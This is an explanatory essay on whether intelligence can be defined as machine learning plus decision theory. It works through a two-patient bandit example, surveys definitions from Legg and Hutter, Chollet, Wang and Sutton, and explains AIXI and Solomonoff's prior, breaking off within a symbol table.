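# Intelligence as machine learning plus decision theory, and whether that definition supports talk of artificial general intelligence

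## Learning, deciding, and the claim that together they are intelligence

Machine learning studies systems that form predictions from data. Decision theory studies how to choose the best action under uncertainty, given what might happen and how good or bad each outcome would be. Several researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that intelligence is the two combined. On this learning-plus-decision definition, a system is intelligent insofar as it learns what is likely to follow from its actions and picks the action with the highest expected value.

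The proposal appeals to people who want an operational definition, one that specifies what to measure or build to tell whether intelligence is present. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad competence at roughly the human level, though definitions differ. If intelligence is learning plus deciding, AGI might simply be learning plus deciding over a wide range of problems. Whether that makes the term clear or meaningless depends a good deal on what the two parts are and how they fit together.

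A small medical example involves both learning and deciding. A doctor has two patients with the same illness and sees how the first fares before treating the second. Treatment A is old and succeeds half the time. Treatment B is new, and its success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The doctor wants as many cures as possible. In AI terms, the doctor is an agent (a system that receives observations and chooses actions) and the patients are its environment (what the agent acts on and gets observations and rewards from). Each cure is a reward of 1. A policy is a rule that gives the doctor's choice for every possible history of treatments and results.

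### Learning from data

The doctor starts with a prior, the probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it sees data. A simple prior for treatment B is the uniform one, under which every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average of those rates is 1/2, so the doctor initially gives B the same chance as A of curing the first patient.

Bayes' rule turns prior probabilities into revised ones. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If B cures the first patient, a success rate of 0.8 now carries four times the weight of a rate of 0.2, because it made the cure four times as likely. The density over possible rates θ changes from 1 to 2θ, and the chance that B cures the next patient is the average of θ under the new weights, ∫θ·2θ dθ = 2/3. If B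 had failed, the same calculation would give 1/3. After s cures in n patients, the prediction is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With 70 cures in 100 patients, it is 71/102, or about 0.70, and the prior hardly matters.

The prediction about the next patient is what matters, and a learner can sometimes make it without settling on a theory of the treatment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes induction as finding rules in past data and using them to guess future data. He argues that every such problem, including classification, can be framed as predicting the next item in a sequence. In *The Essence of Intelligence is Appropriate Action*, Poole and Mackworth (2026) describe one version of induction, supervised learning, in which a learner estimates the probability of y given x from many pairs (x, y). For example, x might be chills and fever, and y might be hepatitis. The learner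 might store these probabilities in a table, a decision tree or a neural network.

Bayes' rule does not supply the prior, and more data can only partly replace one. Poole and Mackworth note that a standard medical terminology lists over 100,000 diseases and other ailments. These form about as many pairs as there are people on Earth, and just 40 diseases have more possible combinations than there are people who have ever lived. No hospital's records could cover every combination, so a learner needs some assumption about how diseases combine. Hutter wants an assumption that would work for every problem, and takes it from Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

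### Choosing by expected utility

To choose a treatment using a forecast of 2/3, the doctor needs a utility, which is a number for how good each outcome is, and a rule for combining utilities with probabilities. The standard rule is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the largest total. If each cure is worth 1, an action's expected utility is the expected number of cures. If B has already cured one patient and a single patient remains, B has an expected utility of 2/3 and A has 1/2, so the doctor should give B.

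The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive such numbers from an agent's preferences. The agent chooses between having some outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The utility of the outcome is the value of p at which the agent is indifferent between the two. If the agent's preferences satisfy a few consistency assumptions, it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

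Their lotteries have known odds, as roulette does, but treatment B does not. *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* (1990) describes this as the difference between decisions under risk and decisions under uncertainty, and associates the second kind with the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage started only from preferences among actions. He proposed a small set of axioms for those preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies them ranks actions by expected utility, as Joyce (2009) explains in *Savage's Theory*. The theorem derives both the utilities and the agent's own probabilities from those preferences.

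Savage's result had its largest effect in economics. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011) describes the economist's rational agent as one that assigns probabilities to whatever it does not know, revises them by Bayes' rule when information arrives, and maximises expected utility. The first two are learning and the third is deciding, so economists had an account of rationality very close to the learning-plus-decision definition well before AI researchers offered that definition as an account of intelligence. Giocoli adds that Savage had set out to rebuild statistics on this basis and admitted that he had failed.

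Most real problems involve a series of choices, each of which affects the next. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed the general method, dynamic programming, in the 1950s. It solves the last choice first, for every situation the agent might then be in, then uses the resulting values to solve the choice before it, and so on back to the start.

### Acting in order to learn

Applied to the doctor, Bellman's method begins with the second patient. If B cured the first one, the best remaining choice is B, worth 2/3. If B failed, the best choice is A, worth 1/2. If the doctor began with A there is no news about B, and either treatment is worth 1/2. Stepping back to the first patient gives these totals:

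| Policy | First patient | Second patient | Expected cures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| B for both, whatever happens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| B first, then B after a cure and A after a failure | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 | 1.083 |
| B first, then A after a cure and B after a failure | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/3 | 0.917 |

Gaining the extra 0.083 expected cures requires both learning and a decision rule. Learning alone would update the estimate for B to 2/3 or 1/3 after the first patient, but would not select a treatment for the next. Without learning, the estimate for B would stay at 1/2, so the treatments would appear equally good and any choice would give 1.0 expected cures.

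Learning and deciding also fall slightly short if each is done one patient at a time. A doctor who updates correctly but always picks the best treatment for the current patient has no reason to start with B. If A's success rate is 0.52, that doctor gives A twice, for 1.04 expected cures, and never learns anything about B. Starting with B lowers the first patient's chance of a cure by 0.02 but raises the expected total to 1.093. Starting with B gives the higher total as long as A's rate is below 5/9. The gain comes from choosing a treatment partly for what it will reveal, which is neither prediction nor choice based on existing predictions. The tension between trying things to learn about them and using what one already believes to be best is usually called exploration versus exploitation.

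Exploration is worth more when there are more patients. With three patients, and A's cure rate back at one half, the best policy yields an average of 1.667 cures, compared with 1.5 from giving everyone A. As the number of patients grows, the average approaches 0.625 cures per patient, which is what a doctor who knew B's true rate from the start would get.

This is the smallest case of what statisticians call the two-armed bandit problem, after a slot machine with two levers. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces it to the biostatistician William Thompson in 1933. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered a player who chooses between two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for each head. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks with it can lose up to 50 cents a toss, on average, compared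 with someone who knows the better coin. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails cuts the worst case to about 17 cents. Robbins then gave a rule that brings the average loss per toss toward zero for any two coins: toss whichever has the better average so far, but also toss each coin at fixed, increasingly rare times regardless of its average. The forced tosses never stop, because an agent that stops exploring can keep tossing the worse coin forever. Robbins saw the problem as a simplified form of the question of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience."

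Doctors have been slower to adopt it than the example might suggest. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, the statistician Donald Berry recalls that he thought bandits were ideal models for trials, but clinical researchers strongly disagreed. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013) give a major reason in *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*. Steering patients towards the treatment that seems to be winning helps more of them, but it can considerably reduce the trial's power to detect a real difference between treatments. The dispute can be described as a difference in utilities. Berry counted cures among the patients being treated, while a trial designer may care more about reliable knowledge for everyone who falls ill later. Learning cannot settle which of those to count, and that choice has to be made before expected utility can be calculated.

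Learning and acting are also hard to separate because observation alone can mislead a system about the effects of actions. In an invented example from Poole and Mackworth, giving people a vaccine would lower the rate of hepatitis from 2.8% to 1.0%. But people get vaccinated mostly where hepatitis is common, so 9.8% of vaccinated people have it, and a system that only observed might conclude that the vaccine is dangerous. Poole and Mackworth conclude that nobody can learn the effects of actions from observation alone. That is a bit too strong, since someone who knew to compare people within the same region could correct the error from records. But they would first need that knowledge about causes, and trying the action is the most direct way to get it.

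### Two halves that were never quite separate

Learning and decision theory were already linked in the 1940s, although the word "plus" suggests two finished fields that still had to be joined. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained to government statisticians that their tests of naval shells used far too many rounds, when an experienced gunnery officer could often see the answer early. According to Giocoli, the complaint reached the statistician Abraham Wald, who devised a test in which the tester decides after every observation whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or fire another round. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) treated the general case, with one cost for wrong actions and another for further sampling.

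Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, turned this into a full theory. His central object, the decision function, takes the data collected so far and returns either a final action or an instruction about what to observe next. It is judged by its risk, which is the expected loss from wrong final actions plus the expected cost of the observations. In one of his illustrations, a factory lot contains an unknown share of defective units, and inspecting all of them costs too much, so the inspector must accept or reject the lot based on a sample. This problem has all the elements of the doctor's, except that the inspector pays for observations and then acts once, whereas each of the doctor's observations is also a patient's treatment.

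Wald's decision functions need not include a learning step. Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, distinguishes between rules that go from data to an inference about the world and then to a decision, and rules that go directly from data to a decision. Wald's theory covers both and applies the same criterion to them. It also doesn't require a prior. Wald used priors as a mathematical convenience but rejected them as a philosophy of probability, and proposed guarding against the worst case instead. Wald's decision theory already included learning from samples, but only as one possible means to good decisions.

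In a 1946 review, the economist Jacob Marschak wrote that in von Neumann's theory, "to be an economic man, one must be a statistical man." In a footnote, he credited Wald with the converse, that a statistical man must be an economic man.

### The claim, and three ways to read it

AI researchers aimed for a theory with a wider scope. Wald assumes that someone has already specified the possible states of the world, the available actions and the losses. Hutter set out to remove the need to specify the possible states. He writes that sequential decision theory solves the problem of acting well if the true probabilities of the environment are known, and that Solomonoff's theory solves the problem of prediction when they are not. In his words, "We combine both ideas and get a parameter-free theory of universal Artificial Intelligence." The result is an ideal agent, AIXI, which replaces the true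 probabilities in Bellman's equations with Solomonoff's universal prior.

The step from learning and deciding to intelligence rests on a premise that Hutter states openly. He grants that intelligence has many aspects, including creativity, pattern recognition, analogy and language, but says that "most, if not all" of them are ways of pursuing a goal, or more precisely of maximising some utility function. Someone who accepts that premise will find the step fairly natural. The claim goes further in its bluntest versions, according to which an agent that learns to collect reward across a wide enough range of circumstances has all there is to intelligence, and the remaining work in AI is to do this efficiently.

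Others keep the general idea but treat learning as less fundamental. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows knowledge, learning, perception and other abilities. On this view, learning results from pursuing reward and is not a separate ingredient. Poole and Mackworth hold that the essence of intelligence is appropriate action and deny, in their subtitle, that it is learning. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, had proposed something similar to Hutter's approach in 1993 but was already warier in 2012. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, a post for the technology-ethics institute IEET, he called it "rather presumptuous" to assume that prediction and reward would characterise minds far beyond the human level.

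These statements are hard to weigh partly because people use the same formula to make three different claims. One is a definition of what the word "intelligence" means, or ought to mean. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which Hutter wrote with Shane Legg, makes this kind of claim. It takes what experts' informal definitions have in common and turns that into a measure meant to capture machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense". A clear counterexample, such as a high-scoring system that nobody on reflection would call intelligent, would count against the definition.

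Another claim is a specification of ideal behaviour, which defines what the best possible agent would do without explaining how anything could do it. AIXI is such a specification. No computer can run it, as Hutter says. The computation time of his cut-down version grows as 2 to the power of the length of the programs it considers, so programs of only 100 bits give a factor of about 10³⁰. These limits are a serious objection to AIXI as an engineering plan but hardly affect its use as a standard.

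The third claim is a recipe for building intelligent systems. David Silver of Google DeepMind wrote it as "RL + DL = general intelligence" on a slide for the 2016 *Deep RL Tutorial* at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns from rewards, supplies the objective. Deep learning (DL), the training of many-layered neural networks, supplies the mechanism. The recipe succeeds if systems built to it work, even if the matching definition of intelligence is poor.

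In the doctor's problem, a machine can meet the specification perfectly while lacking nearly everything in the recipe. Suppose the best policy is written on a card: give B, then give B again if it worked, or A if it did not. A machine that followed the card would have an expected 1.083 cures, and no agent with the same information could do better. Yet the machine has no prior or utilities and never applies Bayes' rule, because somebody else did that work in advance. Savage's theorem does not show otherwise. Preferences that satisfy his axioms fit some set of probabilities and utilities, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out, these need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. The same notes add that real beliefs and desires may still be the best explanation of such preferences, which is plausible for a person but much less so for a machine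 following a card.

Few people would call the card intelligent, probably because it covers so little. If treatment A's success rate rose to 0.6, someone following the card would still give B first, for 1.133 expected cures, although giving A twice would bring 1.2. An agent that redid the calculation would switch to A. The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "general", which has at least two senses here. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls statistical decision theory "entirely general", subject only to a weak mathematical condition, but this describes a framework that fits any problem somebody has first written down. A general agent would have to cope with many problems that nobody had written down for it. The formula "learning plus decision theory" doesn't specify how many problems, of what kinds, or how well the agent would have to do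 on each.

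## Collected definitions of intelligence and what each includes

A definition of intelligence has to bear some relation to what people already mean by the word. To find out what that is, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 71 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from individual psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They include the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that "intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests" and a joint statement with 52 signatories.

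Learning and goals both appear often, but mostly in different parts of the collection. The table shows how many definitions use any form of each word.

| Origin | Definitions | Use "learn" | Use "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Psychologists | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 2 | 9 |

This crude count misses phrases such as "profit by experience" and "the capacity to acquire capacity", which would raise the figures for learning. Still, the two halves of the learning-plus-decision definition seem to come largely from different people, with learning coming from dictionary writers and goals from AI researchers. Only one of the 71 definitions uses both words, and it comes from a 1998 textbook by Poole, Mackworth and Randy Goebel. Poole and Mackworth now deny that learning is the essence of intelligence.

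Legg and Hutter picked out three recurring features from the list. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these to define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition doesn't mention learning, but Legg and Hutter say it is implicit because the ability to learn helps an agent succeed in many environments. Learning is therefore a means to success, and a system that succeeded just as widely without it would be just as intelligent.

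Legg and Hutter reached their definition informally, and it was not independent of what they already believed. It is also the eighth entry in their list of AI researchers' definitions, taken from a paper they had published the year before. The collection probably did less to produce the definition than to show how many others it could cover. Some fit badly. The psychologist Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", for example, mentions neither goals nor environments. Legg and Hutter think that many of the definitions agree once "suitably interpreted", but that agreement depends heavily on the interpretation. The AI researcher Pei Wang, of Temple University, takes the opposite view in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describing the field's working definitions as "not equivalent and even incompatible".

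A collection of definitions is good evidence of how people use a word, and these definitions do overlap, but the overlap doesn't show that the shared part is correct. English speakers once classed whales as fish, and a survey of their definitions would have included that error. Legg and Hutter accept that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct, and defend theirs as more concise, precise and general than most. Those are good qualities, but a definition can also become general by leaving out something important.

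### Asking researchers directly

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 303 complete responses to a survey of researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields, collected between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents chose which of ten criteria were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence". Most chose generalisation (86%), adaptability (83%), reasoning (83%), knowledge acquisition (79%), planning (70%) and goal achievement (55%), while only 23% chose having a body in a physical environment. Their answers were closer to the dictionary definitions in Legg and Hutter's list than to those from AI researchers.

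Part of the gap may come from the survey's wording. It explained goal achievement as "accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks", which sounds narrow, and adaptability as handling new environments and tasks. Choices hardly differed between research fields, but everyone chose from the same short list, which Højer and colleagues had developed from the Legg and Hutter collection. Many people stopped after answering the questions about their own background. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers interested enough to volunteer find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence.

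Wang (2019) proposed that intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources." Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, who had surveyed how professionals define machine intelligence, joined Kristinn Thórisson in editing a set of replies to Wang in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had offered a theory of intelligence, not a definition of AI. Another reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of the proposal but gives success at tasks a slightly larger role than Wang does, which fits better with how people talk about animals and human experts. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, preferred an older definition centered on achieving goals.

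In *Defining Artificial Intelligence!*, Samuel (2026) collected definitions from more than 100 co-authors and reported that the field still lacks shared definitions.

People disagree about how much these differences in definition matter. *Defining Intelligence*, a review of human and AI definitions, argues that inconsistent concepts can fragment research and make it harder for researchers to communicate. In *What is Intelligence?*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser argued that a rough definition was enough to start with. He compared the case to self-driving cars, on which engineers could make progress without first deciding whether the term covered a car guided by a buried cable, or a 1995 car that drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. The comparison is limited because engineers could count accidents and miles whatever they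 called the car, whereas people who disagree about intelligence disagree about what to count.

### Definitions that ask for good decisions

The definition that Sutton defended comes from *What is Artificial Intelligence?* by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck, which also help people get what they want. McCarthy allowed for different kinds and degrees of intelligence in people, animals and machines. He said there was not yet a solid definition that did not depend on human intelligence.

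Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, later narrowed this definition. In a talk at Stanford, Sutton (2023) called intelligence the "domain-independent part" of the ability to achieve goals. McCarthy's definition includes a chess player's knowledge of openings because that knowledge is computational, but Sutton's later definition excludes it because it is useless outside chess.

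Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, organise the field around the rational agent, which picks the action expected to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. This is close to the decision half of the learning-plus-decision definition. An agent in an unfamiliar environment usually has to learn in order to act well, but one that starts with enough knowledge does not.

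Guan, in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, argues that good performance can occur without intelligence. One of Guan's examples is a homeowner who gets rich when local house prices rise, without having foreseen it. This is a weak objection to Russell and Norvig's view, because they judge an action by what the agent could expect, not by how it turned out. A student who gets the right answer to a mathematics problem by blindly following a taught procedure is a harder case. The procedure is reliable, so the student is right to expect success, but we learn little about the student's intelligence from that success.

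Definitions of rationality also differ in how they treat limits on computing. If a rational agent must choose the best possible action every time, a slower processor can make it irrational, and no real machine qualifies. Russell has proposed weaker standards, which Guan reviews. The most useful is probably bounded optimality, which requires only the best program that a given machine can run.

MIRI's working definition takes into account the resources an agent uses. Muehlhauser started from Legg and Hutter's summary and called the ability it describes optimisation power. If two agents are equally good at getting what they want, the one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent. He therefore suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls it efficient cross-domain optimisation. "Cross-domain" is needed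 because a device that does only one thing well, using very few resources, could otherwise get an excellent ratio. Muehlhauser admitted that the definition was still vague. He thought one could make it precise by fixing a standard range of preferences and environments, but the result would then depend on which ones somebody chose.

### Definitions that ask for learning

Wang's definition makes adaptation essential. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he judges a system by whether and how its behaviour changes as its experience grows. Conventional computers already solve many problems better than people do, but in his view they lack flexibility, versatility and originality, and more computing power would not give them these qualities.

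The condition about insufficient knowledge and resources is more controversial. It rules out ideal agents such as AIXI, which has unlimited computation, and this is strange if AIXI is supposed to be the standard that others approach. It also seems to imply that a system stops being intelligent once it has all the memory and time its tasks could require. Wang can reply that this never happens outside mathematics. Sutton, who defines intelligence in terms of achieving goals, similarly argues that the world is so much bigger than any agent that the agent's computing resources are never enough. If so, every real system meets Wang's condition, and his definition separates intelligent systems from others mainly by whether they adapt.

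François Chollet, then at Google, gave learning a more exact role in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He sees two ideas in Legg and Hutter's definition. "Achieving goals" is about skill, while "a wide range of environments" is about coping with tasks the agent may not know in advance. He thinks AI researchers had mostly measured skill, which is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can raise it by building in the answers or supplying enormous amounts of training data. Either way, a system can score highly even if it can do little with something new.

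Skill at chess is decent evidence of general intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned many other things with the same ability. A chess program may have acquired its skill in some other way. Chollet concludes that no single skill demonstrates intelligence in a machine, except the skill of acquiring new skills across many tasks. In his terms, people who credit the program with intelligence confuse the process, which is the programmers' use of their intelligence, with its product, the program.

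Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His formula measures everything against the shortest program that performs a task well enough, whose length in bits stands for how much there is to know about the task. It has three main terms:

- Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program which is still missing even if one has the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training material.
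- Priors are the share that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the share that the training data supply beyond what the system knows at that moment, added up over the whole of training.

For one task and one course of training, the core of the score is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The full measure averages this over the courses of training that bring the system to the required skill, giving more weight to the more likely ones. It then averages over all the tasks in a chosen scope, weighting each by its importance and the skill level required.

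Suppose the shortest good program for a card game is 1,000 bits long, and the best program for the training games supplies 400 of them. The remaining 600 bits make the generalisation difficulty 0.6. A learner that starts with 200 relevant bits and picks up the other 800 from training has priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.8, so it scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.6. A second learner starts with the same 200 bits but keeps forgetting what it has seen, and needs 2,800 bits' worth of useful data to play equally well. It scores 0.6/(0.2 + 2.8), or 0.2. Both would get the same result on a test of skill at the end. If the training games had contained everything needed for the test, the generalisation difficulty would be zero and both learners would score zero.

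Nobody can compute the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offered a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as a practical substitute. The score also depends on someone's choice of scope and weights, so the measure has the same gap as MIRI's. It includes almost nothing about decisions. A system must perform well enough to count as having the skill, but its score doesn't depend on whether it does so by comparing expected utilities.

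### Four awkward cases

The definitions differ most clearly in how they classify systems that lack learning, decision-making, or both. The table applies each definition to a chess engine that no longer learns, a program that only predicts, a thermostat, and a giant lookup table of good answers.

| Definition | Fixed chess engine | Pure predictor | Thermostat | Table of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
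| Computational part of achieving goals | Yes, at chess | If predicting is a goal | Slightly | If looking up is computing |
| Rational agent | Yes, at chess | If forecasts are actions | Yes, in its tiny world | Yes |
| Optimisation per unit of resources | A little: one domain | A little | Barely | Barely: vast memory |
| Adaptation with insufficient resources | No | If it keeps adapting | No | No |
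| Efficiency of acquiring skill | No | If it learns new tasks | No | No |
| Learning plus decision theory | Deciding only | Learning only | Neither | Neither |

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is close to the first case. It chose moves by searching far ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a function that people had tuned. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) complained that AI researchers were applauding systems that worked mainly because of their designers' insight, and insisted that "it matters how the system was made." He argued that a system that depends on manual tuning can't grow beyond what a few programmers can keep in mind. A few days later, he contrasted Deep Blue with the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which assessed and improved its own scoring function.

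That is a good argument for building learning systems, but a weaker one for saying that a fixed engine has no intelligence. The engine finds strong moves in positions that are new to both it and its programmers. People with severe amnesia may form almost no lasting memories and still reason through an unfamiliar puzzle, and few would say they had lost their intelligence. Handling a new situation and retaining something from it are different abilities, and the word "learning" tends to cover both.

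A predictor that only forecasts tomorrow's rain, and gets better every year, has the learning half of the definition in full. One can give it the decision half by calling each forecast an action and accuracy its reward, but then every predictor becomes a decision maker and the decision half no longer excludes anything. It seems better to say that the program learns without deciding, since it never weighs the consequences of its forecasts. There may then be no answer to whether it is more or less intelligent than the chess engine. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an ordering can be partial, with some pairs that nobody can rank, and that a single number for intelligence requires more than an ordering.

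The engineer James Albus wanted a definition that would cover everything from a thermostat to Einstein. By 2016 Sutton also said that a thermostat, a chess program, a person and a corporation all achieve goals to various degrees. He added that having a goal is a relation between a system and an observer. For example, a homeowner does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the house warm, but someone repairing it needs to know about the mechanism, and for that person it has no goal.

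This avoids a fruitless search for real goals inside the thermostat, but it makes goals depend on the observer. On Sutton's account, a weak player can be right that a chess program has the goal of winning, while the programmer who understands it can be right that it has none, so its intelligence seems to vanish as people learn how it works. People have often complained that critics of AI reason this way. Chollet cites the newspaper columnist Fred Reed, who observed that people stop crediting a machine with intelligence once they find out how it works. Sutton would have to explain why the critics are wrong to reason this way if the programmer is right to do so.

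The table of answers is the most serious problem for definitions based on performance. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some length. Each time the other person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types its next line. It would talk as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster. The doctor's card, with its instructions for two patients, was a very small table of the same kind.

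One answer to Block's lookup table is that it could not exist. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Under MIRI's definition, the table scores low because it uses an absurd amount of memory. But Block was arguing about what "intelligence" means, and an imaginary case is enough for that. Even with unlimited memory, the table would only be looking things up, and any intelligence involved would belong to whoever filled it in. Wang's and Chollet's definitions can exclude it more directly, because it never adapts and acquires no skills.

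Some researchers would rather drop the word "intelligence" than settle such cases. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that the word has no stable definition and that evaluators should instead measure generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This is sensible for someone choosing a model, and Block's machine poses no problem for it, because a lookup table that gave good answers would be a good product. But the score depends on the distribution. A table that covers every task in it gets full marks but may fail completely on a new task.

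## AIXI and the universal intelligence measure

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, is the fullest mathematical version of the learning-plus-decision definition. It specifies how an agent should learn, how it should choose, and which hypotheses it should start with. The universal intelligence measure, which Shane Legg and Hutter derived from the same theory, gives every possible agent a score. Both depend heavily on giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

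### The cycle of action, observation and reward

In each cycle k, from the first to the last, m, the agent performs an action aₖ, and the environment then returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. A policy is a rule for the agent's actions, and the environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward for every history and action.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing two wins 64% of rounds and guessing one wins only 32%. A player who doesn't know whether the coins are fair has to find out from the results.

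The agent also learns its goal through the rewards. A designer could build the goal in, but the agent would then have only that one. Nor could the designer simply state the goal, because most agents can't follow instructions in words. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal with food. The animal always wants the treat, but the trainer can use treats to teach many tricks.

### Choosing when the environment is known

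Suppose first that the agent knows the environment's true probabilities, μ. The value V of a history h is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it always chooses as well as possible. Bellman's equation gives this value one cycle at a time:

V(h) = max(a) Σ(o, r) μ(o, r | h, a) × (r + V(h, a, o, r))

The brackets after "max" and "Σ" show what each ranges over. For each action a, the sum covers every pair of observation and reward that could follow. It multiplies the probability of each pair by the reward plus the value of the longer history that results. The maximum then picks the best action. V is zero after the last cycle, so the calculation can start there and work backwards, as it did for the doctor with two patients.

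Textbook versions usually replace the history with a shorter summary, such as the current position on a chessboard. Hutter keeps the whole history, so he doesn't need to assume that a summary contains everything relevant. As a result, no situation occurs twice, and the agent can't simply repeat what worked last time. He describes this part of his theory as ordinary decision theory in new notation. The new part concerns what to do when μ is unknown.

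### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that a learner should treat every computer program as a hypothesis about its data. Imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it a program whose bits come from tossing a fair coin. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), which is 1/1,024 for 10 bits and about one in a million for 20. Solomonoff's prior probability for some data x is the chance that the machine's output starts with x:

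M(x) = Σ(p) 2^(−ℓ(p)), where p ranges over the programs whose output starts with x

The probability that a 1 comes next is then M(x1)/M(x), where x is the data so far and x1 is x followed by a 1. Programs whose output doesn't match the data drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their relative weights.

*Universal Intelligence* gives an example based on IQ test questions. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule "add 2", which gives 10 next. It also fits the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58 next. Solomonoff induction keeps both rules but gives the first much more weight because its program is shorter. If the next number is 58, Solomonoff induction permanently rules out "add 2".

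This works so well because the predictor can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose the data are a string of bits, and the shortest program that generates them is 100 bits long. M then gives the true data a probability of at least 2^(−100), however many bits have arrived. Each time the predictor guesses the next bit wrongly, it must have given the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability M gives the data falls by at least half. More than 100 mistakes would push that probability below 2^(−100), so the predictor makes at most 100, even if the data go on forever. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the general result that the number of errors is at most the length of the shortest program for the data.

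No predictor can avoid mistakes when the data involve chance, but Solomonoff proved that his method's predicted probabilities still approach the true ones. The total error is the expected squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities at each step, summed over all time. According to Hutter, this total is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true probabilities, plus a constant. The result assumes only that some program can compute the true probabilities. Few results in learning theory assume so little, and this one is the best reason to take the learning half of AIXI seriously.

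### The AIXI equation

AIXI puts Solomonoff's prior where Bellman's equation has the unknown μ. The programs now have to respond to the agent's actions, so that each is a complete hypothesis about the environment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent in a single line, which in the notation used above is:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) { (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) }

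The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

| Symbol | Meaning | Half |
|---|---|---|
| aₖ | The action AIXI takes in the current cycle, k | Deciding |
| arg max(aₖ) | The action that makes everything to the right largest | Deciding |
| Σ(oₖ, rₖ) | Add up over every observation and reward that could follow | Deciding |
| … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) | Do the same for each later cycle, up to the last, m | Deciding |
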